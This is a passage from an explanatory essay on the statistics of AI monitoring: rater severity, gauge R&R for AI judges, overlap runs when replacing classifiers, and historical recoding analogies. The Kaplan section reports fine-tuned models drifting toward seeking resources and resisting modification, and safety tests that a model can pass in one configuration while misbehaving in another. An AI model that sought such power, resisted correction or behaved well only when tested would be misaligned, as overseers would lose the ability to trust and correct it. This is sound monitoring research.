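Adding or subtracting a fixed number of percentage points works badly for rare flags. In Zhang and Esposito's data, B flagged critical failures at a rate 7.2 points lower than A in their first shared batch, but from mid-July the gap was always below one point. The gap probably shrank partly because critical failures had become rarer, leaving less to disagree about. An average correction of 2.2 points would have been too small in May and too large in August.

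A Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, avoids some of this trouble by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to hate speech. For a yes/no question, its basic form is:

log-odds of a flag = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater

Here, a rater with a higher "severity" value flags less, which is the opposite of the word's everyday meaning. Strict raters who flag 8% of conversations and lenient raters who flag 4% differ by about 0.74 in log-odds. If the AI system improved until the lenient raters flagged 2%, the same log-odds difference would put the strict raters at about 4.1%, whereas a fixed gap of four percentage points would put them at 6%. This rough calculation treats all conversations as alike, but a real model would estimate each one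 separately.

*Rating the Raters* also placed nine language models on the human scale, and all nine flagged more readily than the median human. So if raters started copying a chatbot's verdicts, the flag rate for hate speech would probably rise. How much it rose could depend on the chatbot, because even models from the same provider sometimes differed widely.

Severity models require enough shared items to link every rater to every other, directly or through other raters. They also usually assume that each rater's strictness stays constant during data collection. When Zhang and Esposito tested this assumption, the gap between reviewers A and B on the overall index varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain. As a check, they calculated the trend from A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and got 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared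 with 0.102 with the adjustment. The similar results support the conclusion that the scores improved, but a drift in A's own standard could have affected both figures. The mix of applicants also changed during the study, and adjusting for reviewers can't correct for that.

### Disagreement that the operator should keep

All of these adjustments treat differences between raters as instrument error, but some raters differ because they disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose 100 messages mock a regional accent. Raters who have the accent flag 60 of them, and other raters flag 20. If one rater in ten has the accent, the average flag rate is 24%. A severity model would treat the raters with the accent as too strict and adjust their ratings towards everyone else's, even though they may be the only ones who recognise the insult.

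*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) suggests training moderation systems on average ratings, how much raters vary, and the demographic characteristics behind that variation. Such a system could adapt to different communities. Similarly, an operator can chart the 60% and the 20% as separate series.

Whether to adjust for a difference between raters depends mainly on the policy. If the policy's text determines the verdict, a rater who decides otherwise has made an error, and the operator can retrain the rater or correct for the difference. If careful readers can defend either verdict, the disagreement is part of the definitional uncertainty described earlier, and the people responsible for the policy have to decide whose judgment counts and record that decision.

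The pattern of disagreement can hint at its cause, but not reliably. A rater who flags more of everything is probably strict, while a gap confined to one topic may reflect knowledge or values. But raters A and B also disagreed mostly on particular questions, such as how long a pause is too long, and a guideline with a limit in seconds could settle much of that. Such a guideline would not resolve a disagreement about whether mocking an accent is harmful.

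## Measuring how much variation the instruments add

An AI judge may score a conversation 0.7 one day and 0.6 the next, and its replacement may give the same conversation 0.8. Factory measurements vary in similar ways, depending on the micrometer and the person reading it. In the 1960s General Motors developed an experiment to measure how much of the spread in a set of readings comes from the measurement process. The experiment passed to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in 1989, according to Wheeler's *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (2011).

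The experiment is called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R. Repeatability is how closely readings agree when the same person measures the same part again with the same gauge, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different people measure it. In AI monitoring, stored conversations replace the parts, and human raters or versions of a judge replace the people measuring them.

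### The crossed design

In the factory study, two or more operators each measure the same three to ten parts two or three times. Statisticians call this design crossed because every operator measures every part. JMP's software guide *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) recommends choosing the operators at random, and the parts at random from the whole range the process produces.

Suppose five versions of an AI judge each score the same 200 conversations three times, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful). Each of the 3,000 scores is a sum:

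score = overall mean + item effect + version effect + item-by-version effect + repetition error

If these effects are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the total variance. The numbers below are invented.

| Component | Meaning | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Some conversations are more harmful than others | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Versions | Some versions score everything higher | 0.004 | 0.063 |
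| Item-by-version | A version is strict about some conversations and lenient about others | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Repetition | The same version gives the same conversation different scores | 0.006 | 0.077 |
| Total | | 0.052 | 0.228 |

The analyst first estimates the repetition component from the variance among the three repeats of each conversation by each version, then averages the repeats to get one score per conversation and version. After the analyst removes the differences between conversations and between versions, these averages have a variance of 0.004. Repetition accounts for 0.002 of this, which is one third of the repetition component because each average covers three repeats. The remaining 0.002 is the item-by-version component. The analyst estimates the version component as the variance of the five version means, minus a tiny allowance for the repetition and item-by-version components,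 and estimates the item component in the same way from the 200 conversation means.

Each part of the design is needed for one of these estimates. Without repeats, the item-by-version effect can't be separated from the repetition error, as Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Without a second version, the data contain no information about differences between versions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises reliability coefficients computed from one judge's verdicts under one prompt, because they can appear to describe the judge when they describe the collection of responses. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) repeated judgments while changing only the random seed, which measures only repeatability.

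Each repeat also has to be a newly generated response. Anand sent repeat requests through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies, so the repetition variance appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem because the logs included an identifier for each response.

Five versions are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If version effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation in this example runs from about 0.04 to 0.18. Wheeler similarly warns that a handful of parts in a factory study gives only a "soft estimate" of how much the product varies.

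### Why 23% and 48% lead to opposite verdicts

The last three components belong to the measurement system, and their variances add up to 0.012, which is 23% of the total variance of 0.052. As a ratio of standard deviations (0.110 to 0.228), the measurement system's share is 48%. Both percentages describe the same data, since 0.48 squared is 0.23.

AIAG's guidelines use standard deviations. According to Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?*, a share under 10% is acceptable, 10% to 30% may be acceptable depending on the application and cost, and anything above 30% needs improvement. At 48%, the judge fails. The 23% is a share of variance, so its matching cut-offs are the squares of the originals, 1% and 9%, and the judge fails those too. Comparing the 23% with the original cut-offs would wrongly place the judge in the middle band.

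The statistician Donald Wheeler judges measurement systems by the share of variance that comes from real differences between items, which gives a much more favorable rating. This share, called the intraclass correlation, is 0.040 ÷ 0.052 here, or 0.77. Wheeler rates systems between 0.5 and 0.8 as "Second Class", the second best of four classes. According to Minitab, such a system weakens the signal of a real change by 11–29%. On a standard control chart, it still has an 88–99% chance of detecting a shift of three standard deviations within ten subgroups of measurements.

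The cut-offs have been disputed for decades. One complaint is that AIAG's percentages do not add up to 100%. In *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies*, Ermer analyses a data set in which equipment, operators and parts account for 15.68%, 17.76% and 97.18% of the total, a sum of 130.62%. These percentages are based on standard deviations, which must be squared before they can be added as shares of a total. Ermer warns that a company misled by these figures might spend money on a good gauge when it should be fixing its production process.

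Critics also object that the cut-offs seem arbitrary. *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (SPC for Excel, 2018) found no justification for 10% and 30%. In its example data, the measurement system's standard deviation is 32% of the total, which AIAG's guidelines class as unacceptable. Yet about 90% of the variance comes from the parts, which makes the same gauge First Class under Wheeler's system. SPC for Excel sells software for both methods. Its page quotes a caution in AIAG's manual against judging a system by these thresholds alone. Wheeler recalls presenting the objections to the AIAG group in 1992, and says that it "gave me a award and changed very little". He was still making the same case in *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (2021).

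Minitab traces AIAG's stricter standard to car making, where individual parts have to meet tight tolerances, while Wheeler's classes come from work on detecting shifts in a process average. An AI judge may be used both to decide individual cases and to track an average. If its score decides whether to suspend a particular user, an error of 0.11 can put that user on the wrong side of the cutoff, so a strict standard makes sense. If the operator only charts the weekly mean, most of the repetition error averages out.

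Either percentage also depends on which conversations the operator chose. If the 200 conversations were more alike, with an item variance of 0.010, the same judge would account for 55% of the variance and drop to Third Class. An operator could make a judge look better by testing it on a mixture of greetings and blatant threats. A judge also looks worse when the product improves, because real variation shrinks and measurement error makes up more of the total. It is therefore better to report the standard deviations along with any percentage.

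### Agreement statistics for yes-or-no labels

This arithmetic works poorly for flags because they record only yes or no, not an amount. The international ISO 5725 standards for measurement precision assume numerical readings with normally distributed errors. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Statistical Analysis for Evaluating the Precision of Binary Measurement Methods* (2024), those standards are mathematically unsuitable for yes-or-no results, and a separate ISO technical report collects five methods for such data.

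The operator can keep the crossed design and count agreements. Repeatability is then the share of repeated verdicts by the same version that match, and reproducibility is the share of verdicts that match between versions. When problems are rare, both shares will be high even if the judge is inconsistent on the problem cases, because nearly every conversation is an easy "no". Two other statistics help with this. Cohen's kappa, used earlier for AI judges, corrects for chance agreement. Positive agreement ignores the conversations that neither version flagged, and equals twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both versions.

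Even when used together, these statistics can miss the change that matters most to a monitoring team. In the table, two replacements for an old judge each score the same 1,000 conversations that the old judge scored.

| | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | 15 | 15 |
| Flagged only by the old judge | 15 | 5 |
| Flagged only by the replacement | 15 | 25 |
| Flagged by neither | 955 | 955 |
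| Raw agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Flag rate, old judge → replacement | 3% → 3% | 2% → 4% |

Replacement B doubles the flag rate, but its agreement statistics are almost the same as A's. The operator therefore also needs to know the difference between the two flag rates and how many disagreements went each way. A split of 25 to 5 would happen by chance only about three times in 10,000 if both judges were equally likely to flag. For more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa replaces Cohen's.

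Another approach is to recover a numerical scale from the probabilities that a judge gives to its possible verdicts. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use this approach in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* to adapt gauge R&R to panels of 5 to 17 AI judges. They convert each probability to log-odds, then split the log-odds into effects of the item, the judge and the test conditions, such as the order in which two answers appear.

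Their results also show that agreement among judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. On five benchmarks, the panel's majority vote was wrong on 19–37% of items, and judges with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason. Ba and colleagues use their model to rank verdicts by risk of error without knowing the correct answers. On the MMLU exam questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of all test items but only 6% of the half the model ranked safest. On LLMBar, a smaller benchmark, the error rate fell only from 37% to 24%.

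### Why scoring more conversations does not help

Return to the numerical scores, and suppose that one version of the judge scores 10,000 conversations once each. The variance of their mean is:

version variance + (item + item-by-version + repetition variance) ÷ number of conversations

The effects in brackets differ from one conversation to the next, so they mostly average out, leaving a sampling error of √(0.048 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.0022. The version effect is the same in all 10,000 scores, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Its standard deviation is √0.004, or 0.063, about 29 times larger than the sampling error. A million conversations would cut the sampling error to 0.0002, but the total error would still be 0.063.

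As long as the same version stays in use, it shifts every week's mean equally, and the chart can show real changes of about 0.01. When the version changes, the mean can jump by much more, because the difference between two randomly chosen versions has a standard deviation of 0.089. Error bars based on the number of conversations would still be a few thousandths wide, so the jump would look like overwhelming evidence that the AI system had changed.

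It helps to have both versions score the same conversations. With 1,000 conversations, each scored once by each version, the difference between the versions has a standard error of only 0.004.

The operator also has to choose a statistic that reflects the difference. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses two forms of the intraclass correlation. The consistency form measures whether judges rank answers alike and ignores constant shifts between judges, while the absolute-agreement form counts those shifts as error. In the example, consistency is 0.040 ÷ 0.048, or 0.83, and absolute agreement is 0.77. If the version variance were ten times larger, absolute agreement would fall to 0.45, but consistency would still be 0.83.

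Two judge models can rank answers similarly but differ in their average scores. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 rate answers on a seven-point scale and Claude Opus 5 re-rate 176 of them. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88, but Opus scored 0.36 points lower on average. Kaplan had decided in advance that differences within 0.3 points were too small to matter in practice, so switching from Sonnet to Opus halfway through would have looked like a meaningful decline in quality even if the answers had not changed. A third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from Sonnet by only 0.02 points on average.

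A constant shift does no harm when one judge scores both of the systems being compared. However, a judge may also favour particular systems, and more items cannot remove that preference either. Anand measured this with 350,000 judgments, in which nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge and unlimited items, reliability approaches a ceiling:

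ceiling = system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges. Three of them were unusual choices, including a deliberately weak judge, and without those three the ceiling was 0.80. With 30 questions, a reliability of 0.8 required 25 judges in the nine-judge analysis and five in the six-judge analysis. Across four sets of questions at their usual sizes, the smallest difference between systems that a single judge could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was smaller, at 0.28 points.

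Changing the question the judges were asked helped more than adding judges or items. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But the position bias described earlier remained. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

### Experiments that repeat the judging

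Several experiments from 2026 measured these components for current and recent judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores was measurement error. When the two judges' scores were pooled, noise within questions made up 44.7% of the variance. The paper attributes all of this noise to the judges' randomness, but the share is larger than either judge's own error share, so it may include other differences, such as one between the two judges.

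Kaplan's Claude judge was more consistent. When it rated a fifth of the answers a second time, 86% of the ratings were identical and the rest differed by one point. Its inconsistency made up 8% of the variance in the comparisons between models. This share is low partly because the variance also included the randomness of the models that wrote the answers.

Differences between judges tend to be harder to average away. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from several providers score the same texts on a range of qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the texts. The rest arose because some providers' models scored everything higher or lower than others did, or because the models disagreed about particular texts. But for sentiment, the texts accounted for 74%. A judge's figures for one type of harm may therefore be a poor guide to its figures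 for another.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) also separates the randomness in a model's answers from the differences in how judges score them. For answers from five models, that randomness contributed at most 9% of the variance of a single score, and differences between judges 18–29%. Most of these designs compare different judges at one time, but a monitoring team mainly needs to compare successive versions of the same judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, includes both such pairs of versions and repeated scoring.

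### Kaplan's instrument for detecting behavioural drift

A gauge study measures how much the readings vary, but the operator also needs to know whether the whole procedure would detect a real change in the AI system. Kaplan (2026) tested this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by causing changes of known strength.

The October study used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases. A third set had 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate language model, which Kaplan calls the classifier, labelled every reply as aligned or not.

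The null test compares two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero. Across 40 versions and settings of the models, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan's September study had added a stricter null test, which ran the unmodified model through speed-up software in a mode that should not affect answer quality. This exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality. A monitoring team could likewise send identical conversations through an old and a new logging pipeline.

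To set the known doses, Kaplan trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan always compared against the copy trained only on correct answers, because any extra training can change a model's behaviour.

To account for the noise, Kaplan had the classifier label 600 replies a second time. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time and contributed 2–16% of the variability in each comparison. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would. That may not hold for monitoring rare problems, where flipping 1% of verdicts raised the flag rate by about two-thirds in an earlier example.

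Finally, a result of "no detectable drift" could mean that the test was too weak, so Kaplan uses the 90% confidence interval to report how large a change could still be hidden. With Qwen's reasoning on, the test could detect changes of about 3 points on self-interest. Without reasoning, the answers varied more, and the limit was roughly 6.5 to 11 points for the two models. Halving any of these limits takes four times as many questions.

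The table gives the fall in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, and readings of the model's internal activity changed along with it. In another experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5 in the copy trained on 75% harmful answers. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a safety test in one configuration and misbehave in another.

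The results also show that a bound applies only to the configuration tested. For the 75% copy with reasoning on, Kaplan could rule out a change of more than 2.9 points, yet the copy was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Even for the tested configuration, 2.9 is probably too low, because it leaves out differences between rented servers, where readings of the unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points. A null test cannot reveal such differences if both sets of answers come from the same server, because it then measures only repeatability.

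A single overall score would also have missed the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful copy's self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but its overall score changed by no more than the noise.

### Whether a fixed judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it tests, because its errors cancel as long as they are the same before and after a change. The observation equation from the start makes it possible to check this. If p₁ and p₂ are the true problem rates before and after, and sensitivity and specificity stay constant, subtracting one flag rate from the other gives:

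change in flag rate = (p₂ − p₁) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The false-positive term, 1 − specificity, has disappeared, so constant false positives cancel. Missed problems and false flags still shrink the change, by the factor called Youden's J. The example classifier (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.99) has a J of 0.89, so a rise of 0.5 points in the true rate appears as 0.445 points.

Kaplan's own data include a larger reduction. In a separate check on medical advice already known to be harmful or correct, the classifier labelled 77% of the harmful answers harmful and none of the correct ones, so J was about 0.77. With reasoning off, it labelled 54% of the fully harmful Qwen copy's answers harmful. Dividing by 0.77 gives a true rate of about 70%, if the classifier does equally well on the copy's own answers. Kaplan acknowledges that the reported rates are too low.

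This shrinkage weakens the conclusion that a better classifier would barely help. Labelling replies twice shows where a classifier is inconsistent, but not which harmful answers it misses every time. If the noise stays the same, a test with a J of 0.77 needs about 1.7 times as many questions (1 ÷ 0.77²) to detect the same change as one with a perfect classifier.

The null test is weak evidence that errors cancel, though Kaplan also cites it as direct evidence. A judge that labelled every reply "aligned" would pass every null test because it would give both sets of answers the same score. The known doses are much better evidence, because that judge's scores would not change with the dose. An operator can run a similar test on a classifier by replacing 1% of a batch of harmless conversations with known violations. With a J of 0.89, the flag rate should rise by 0.89 percentage points.

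For the errors to cancel, their rates must also stay the same when the AI system changes, and keeping the judge fixed does not guarantee that. For example, an update might lead the chatbot to write more crime fiction, which the unchanged classifier often misreads. If specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.985, the extra false flags raise the flag rate by about 0.5 percentage points, slightly more than it would rise if the true problem rate doubled. Fiedler's biology example, described earlier, shows how large such differences in error rates can be, though they may be smaller between two versions of the same model.

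Something similar seems to have affected Kaplan's weaker results. The classifier had trouble with replies that misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of the model's own. It still labelled them aligned or not aligned. When Kaplan set these replies aside, the main findings survived, but three small effects no longer differed clearly from zero:

| Comparison | Change, all replies (points) | Change, unclear replies removed |
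|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on correct medical advice vs unmodified, reasoning off | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen trained on risky vs prudent financial advice, reasoning on | −6.1 | −4.5 |
| Unmodified Qwen on a later server vs the first | −2.8 | −0.3 |

If the errors on these replies had cancelled completely, removing the replies should have changed the estimates only by chance. Part of the change may still be chance, since removing replies leaves fewer to compare. But the server comparison used the same model and classifier, and nearly all of its apparent drift came from replies that the classifier handled badly.

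If the judge changes between the two readings, the false-positive terms no longer cancel, and the difference in flag rates includes the difference between the judges' error rates, as in the false alarm described at the start. An operator who has followed Kaplan's advice to keep every reply can correct this by having a single judge score the stored replies from before and after the change.

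## Replacing an instrument without losing the time series

An operator who plans a replacement can keep the old conversations and the old judge, and can measure how far the new instrument shifts the signal before anyone relies on it. The operator freezes the old version, has both versions score the same conversations (an overlap run), and compares the difference between the scores with a limit chosen beforehand. The operator then publishes the difference and switches to the new version.

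Freezing means keeping a working copy of everything that determines a verdict. An operator can only partly freeze a hosted model, because the provider can change what runs behind a pinned name or withdraw the version. During the essay-scoring audit in *LLM Judges as Raters*, one of the 12 judges became unavailable after scoring the Portuguese essays, so the study has no English results for it. Operators should therefore run the overlap well before the old version's retirement date.

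These steps still matter when the new version is the next release of the same model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges along two upgrade paths and found a robust gain at only one step between neighbouring versions, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion.

### Scoring the past again

A monitoring team that replaces a classifier can run the new one on last year's conversations. If it scores 20,000 transcripts drawn at random from the past 12 months, it can compare the two classifiers over a full year of holidays, product launches and new jailbreaks, and the scoring might take a day. A weather service can't measure last year's air with a new thermometer, so it has to run the old and new thermometers side by side, and it learns only how they compare in the weather of those months.

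US health statisticians did something similar with death certificates when the country moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999. To measure the effect, staff took deaths from 1996 that had been coded under the old revision and recoded them under the new one. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) covers 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths and gives a comparability ratio for each cause, which is the new count divided by the old. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982, because the new rules treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions and assign the death to the other condition. Someone unaware of the rule change could mistake the resulting 30% drop for a real decline in deaths.

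The missing 20% of records came disproportionately from certain causes of death. The coding software rejected more than 450,000 certificates, including many with rare causes or complications of surgery, and staff coded only 13,703 of these by hand in time. About 40,000 more were left out because the cause of death was at first pending or wrong, and nobody updated the stored input files when the correction arrived. Almost all of those were deaths from external causes, particularly suicides and homicides.

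Transcripts can go missing in the same selective way. A new judge may refuse to score the worst conversations or fail on the longest ones, and someone may have redacted a transcript after the old classifier scored it. The operator should count these cases and check what they have in common. It also helps to rerun the old classifier instead of reusing its stored scores. If the new scores differ from the stored ones by more than the classifier's usual variation between runs, either the classifier has changed or the stored text differs from what it originally scored.

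Three things can take the advantage over the thermometer away altogether:

- **Retention limits.** If the operator deletes transcripts after 30 days, the overlap can cover only the past month.
- **Privacy rules.** Some users will have had their conversations deleted, some customers' contracts forbid storage, and the rules may not allow old transcripts to go to a new vendor. The conversations that remain may be unlike the rest.
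- **Fields never logged.** If the new monitor reads an AI agent's tool calls and the old log kept only the text, old transcripts can test only a weakened form of the monitor.

In these cases the operator, like the weather service, has to run both versions on live traffic before the switch. This requires storing only the two verdicts, so it may be permissible where storing the text is not.

### An overlap of 20,000 transcripts

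Suppose both versions of a classifier score the same 20,000 transcripts, with these results.

| | New version flags | New version does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Old version does not flag | 120 | 19,580 | 19,700 |
| Total | 380 | 19,620 | 20,000 |

The flag rate rises from 1.50% to 1.90%, a difference of 0.40 percentage points. Only the conversations on which the versions disagree contribute to it:

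difference = (120 − 40) ÷ 20,000 = 0.40 points

standard error = √(120 + 40 − 80² ÷ 20,000) ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.063 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 0.28 to 0.52 points. If each version had scored a separate sample of 20,000 conversations, the interval would have been about 0.15 to 0.65, and matching the precision of the shared sample would have required more than four times as many conversations. The calculation assumes the conversations are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if, for example, one customer sent a thousand nearly identical requests.

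Whether 0.40 points is too much depends on the equivalence margin, the largest difference the operator is willing to ignore. Suppose the operator wants to investigate a real rise of 0.2 points and so sets the margin at 0.2 in either direction. The new version passes the usual equivalence test if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.50, so the new version clearly fails.

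An ordinary significance test can't replace an equivalence test, because almost any new version will pass it if the overlap is small. With 1,000 transcripts and the same rates, the old version would flag 15, the new one 19, and both would flag 13 of the same transcripts. The difference is still 0.40 points, but its 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.95, so a team could report "no significant difference". An equivalence test would fail with an overlap this small. If two versions have the same flag rate but disagree on 0.8% of conversations, the share in this example, the operator needs about 17,000 transcripts for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.2 points, and about 68,000 at a margin of 0.1 points.

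The operator has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because someone who wants to ship the new classifier can always find a margin that it meets. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) derived their margins from the data, so they describe them as bounds on the effects they can exclude and do not claim equivalence.

A total can also stay almost the same while its parts change substantially in opposite directions. Anderson and colleagues found a ratio of 1.0068 for all cancers together, but 0.9837 for cancers of the lung and airways and 1.1251 for the group of other and unspecified cancers. Operators therefore need separate margins, as well as separate error rates, for each language and type of harm. Experts should also read the conversations on which the versions disagree, 160 in this example. If the 40 that only the old version flagged include the most serious violations,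 the new version may be worse even though it flags more.

For judges that give numerical scores, Zhang and Yang suggest checking for three kinds of change, each with its own remedy. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same set of research proposals.

| Change of version | What happened to the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, for weak and strong proposals alike | Calibrate the new scores |
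| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations, more lenient on strong ones by 0.43 | Score the old items again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't deploy |

The average alone would have made the Mistral change look like a moderate shift towards leniency. About 200 calls on a set of 48 anchor proposals were enough to tell the three cases apart. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data, although the same thresholds later gave sensible diagnoses for two pairs of commercial models. The anchors also exaggerated Gemma's shift. Its new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a larger pool of ordinary proposals.

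Numerical scores need much smaller overlaps than rare flags do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-scoring 20 essays would usually have caught four of the five version changes, and 100 essays would have caught the smallest.

### Why one ratio does not fit every period

With the overlap done, it is natural to multiply all the old flag rates by 380 ÷ 300, or 1.27, and carry on with one continuous chart. The observation equation shows what is wrong with this. The ratio of the two flag rates at a true problem rate p is:

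ratio = (1 − new specificity + p × new J) ÷ (1 − old specificity + p × old J)

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, as before. Because p appears in both the top and the bottom, the ratio generally changes when the true rate does.

The direction of the change depends on why the new version raises more flags, which can't be determined from the overlap counts. Suppose the true rate during the overlap was 1%, or 200 problems among the 20,000 transcripts. The 80 extra flags could all be false, or they could all be real problems that the old version missed. Both explanations fit the overlap table exactly, but they imply different ratios for other weeks.

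| | Extra flags are false | Extra flags are real |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Old version: share of harmless conversations flagged | 0.61% | 1.01% |
| New version: sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New version: share of harmless conversations flagged | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Flags at a true rate of 0.25%, old → new | 166 → 247 (ratio 1.49) | 227 → 247 (ratio 1.09) |
| Flags at a true rate of 1%, old → new | 300 → 380 (ratio 1.27) | 300 → 380 (ratio 1.27) |
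| Flags at a true rate of 3%, old → new | 658 → 736 (ratio 1.12) | 496 → 736 (ratio 1.48) |

For an earlier week with a true rate of 3%, multiplying the old count of 658 by 1.27 gives about 833 if the extra flags are false. When the new version later reports 736 for an equally bad week, the chart wrongly shows a 12% improvement. If the extra flags are real, the same multiplication gives about 628, and the chart wrongly shows a 17% deterioration.

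Adding a constant 0.40 points works well in the false-flag case, where the gap stays close to 80 flags at every true rate, but badly in the other case, where it ranges from 20 to 240. So the operator has to know whether the extra flags are false before choosing a correction, which is another reason to have experts read the disagreements.

If the experts also read the 260 shared flags, the operator can use separate ratios for real and false flags. In the false-flag case, the old version raised 180 real flags and 120 false ones, while the new version raised 180 and 200, so the ratios are 1.00 and 1.67. The earlier week had 540 real flags and 118 false ones, which convert to 540 + 196 = 736, the right answer. This method requires saved expert verdicts from the earlier weeks and error rates that have not changed since then. The Rogan–Gladen correction can make the same conversion from estimated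 error rates, with the wide uncertainty described earlier. Re-scoring the earlier week avoids the problem if the transcripts survive.

Deaths from Alzheimer's disease show the problem in real data. The ninth revision had two categories, "Alzheimer's disease" and "presenile dementia", and the tenth counts nearly all the deaths in both as Alzheimer's disease. In 1996 the two categories had 21,397 and 11,877 deaths, and the comparability ratio was 1.5536. By 1998 they had 22,725 and 15,672, because doctors were reporting Alzheimer's-type dementia more often. Anderson and colleagues put the 1998 ratio at 1.69 or more and suggest it could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. An analyst who applied the 1996 ratio to the 1998 deaths would get about 35,300 instead of 38,400, and the shortfall would look like a 9% rise in deaths in 1999.

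*Comparability ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a final ratio of 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease. CDC recommends multiplying a cause's 1998 death rate by its ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate, but cautions that the ratios may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes, whose causes of death differ. Likewise, a classifier ratio calculated from all traffic may not suit Portuguese conversations alone.

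### The parallel survey of 1992–1994

An overlap can also mislead if the two instruments don't measure the same things under the same conditions. The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 households a month. Before introducing a new questionnaire and laptop interviewing in January 1994, the government tested them for 18 months on a separate sample of 12,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the two surveys for 1993 and expected the redesign to raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points.

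In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method, and the parallel survey switched to the old one until May. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) reports that the parallel survey still showed higher unemployment than the main survey. If the new method raised the rate, the parallel survey should now have shown lower unemployment. Something about the parallel survey itself was raising the rate, whichever method it used.

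The swap made it possible to separate the two effects:

gap before January 1994 = parallel-survey effect + method effect

gap after January 1994 = parallel-survey effect − method effect

Half the sum of the gaps is the effect of the parallel survey, and half the difference is the effect of the method. Using a fuller model that allows for sampling error, Polivka and Miller estimated an effect of 0.41 points for the parallel survey and 0.079 points for the new method (standard error 0.076). So the new method had little or no effect on the overall rate, and most of the predicted rise came from the parallel survey. A separate estimate from payroll data and unemployment insurance claims was also about 0.08 points.

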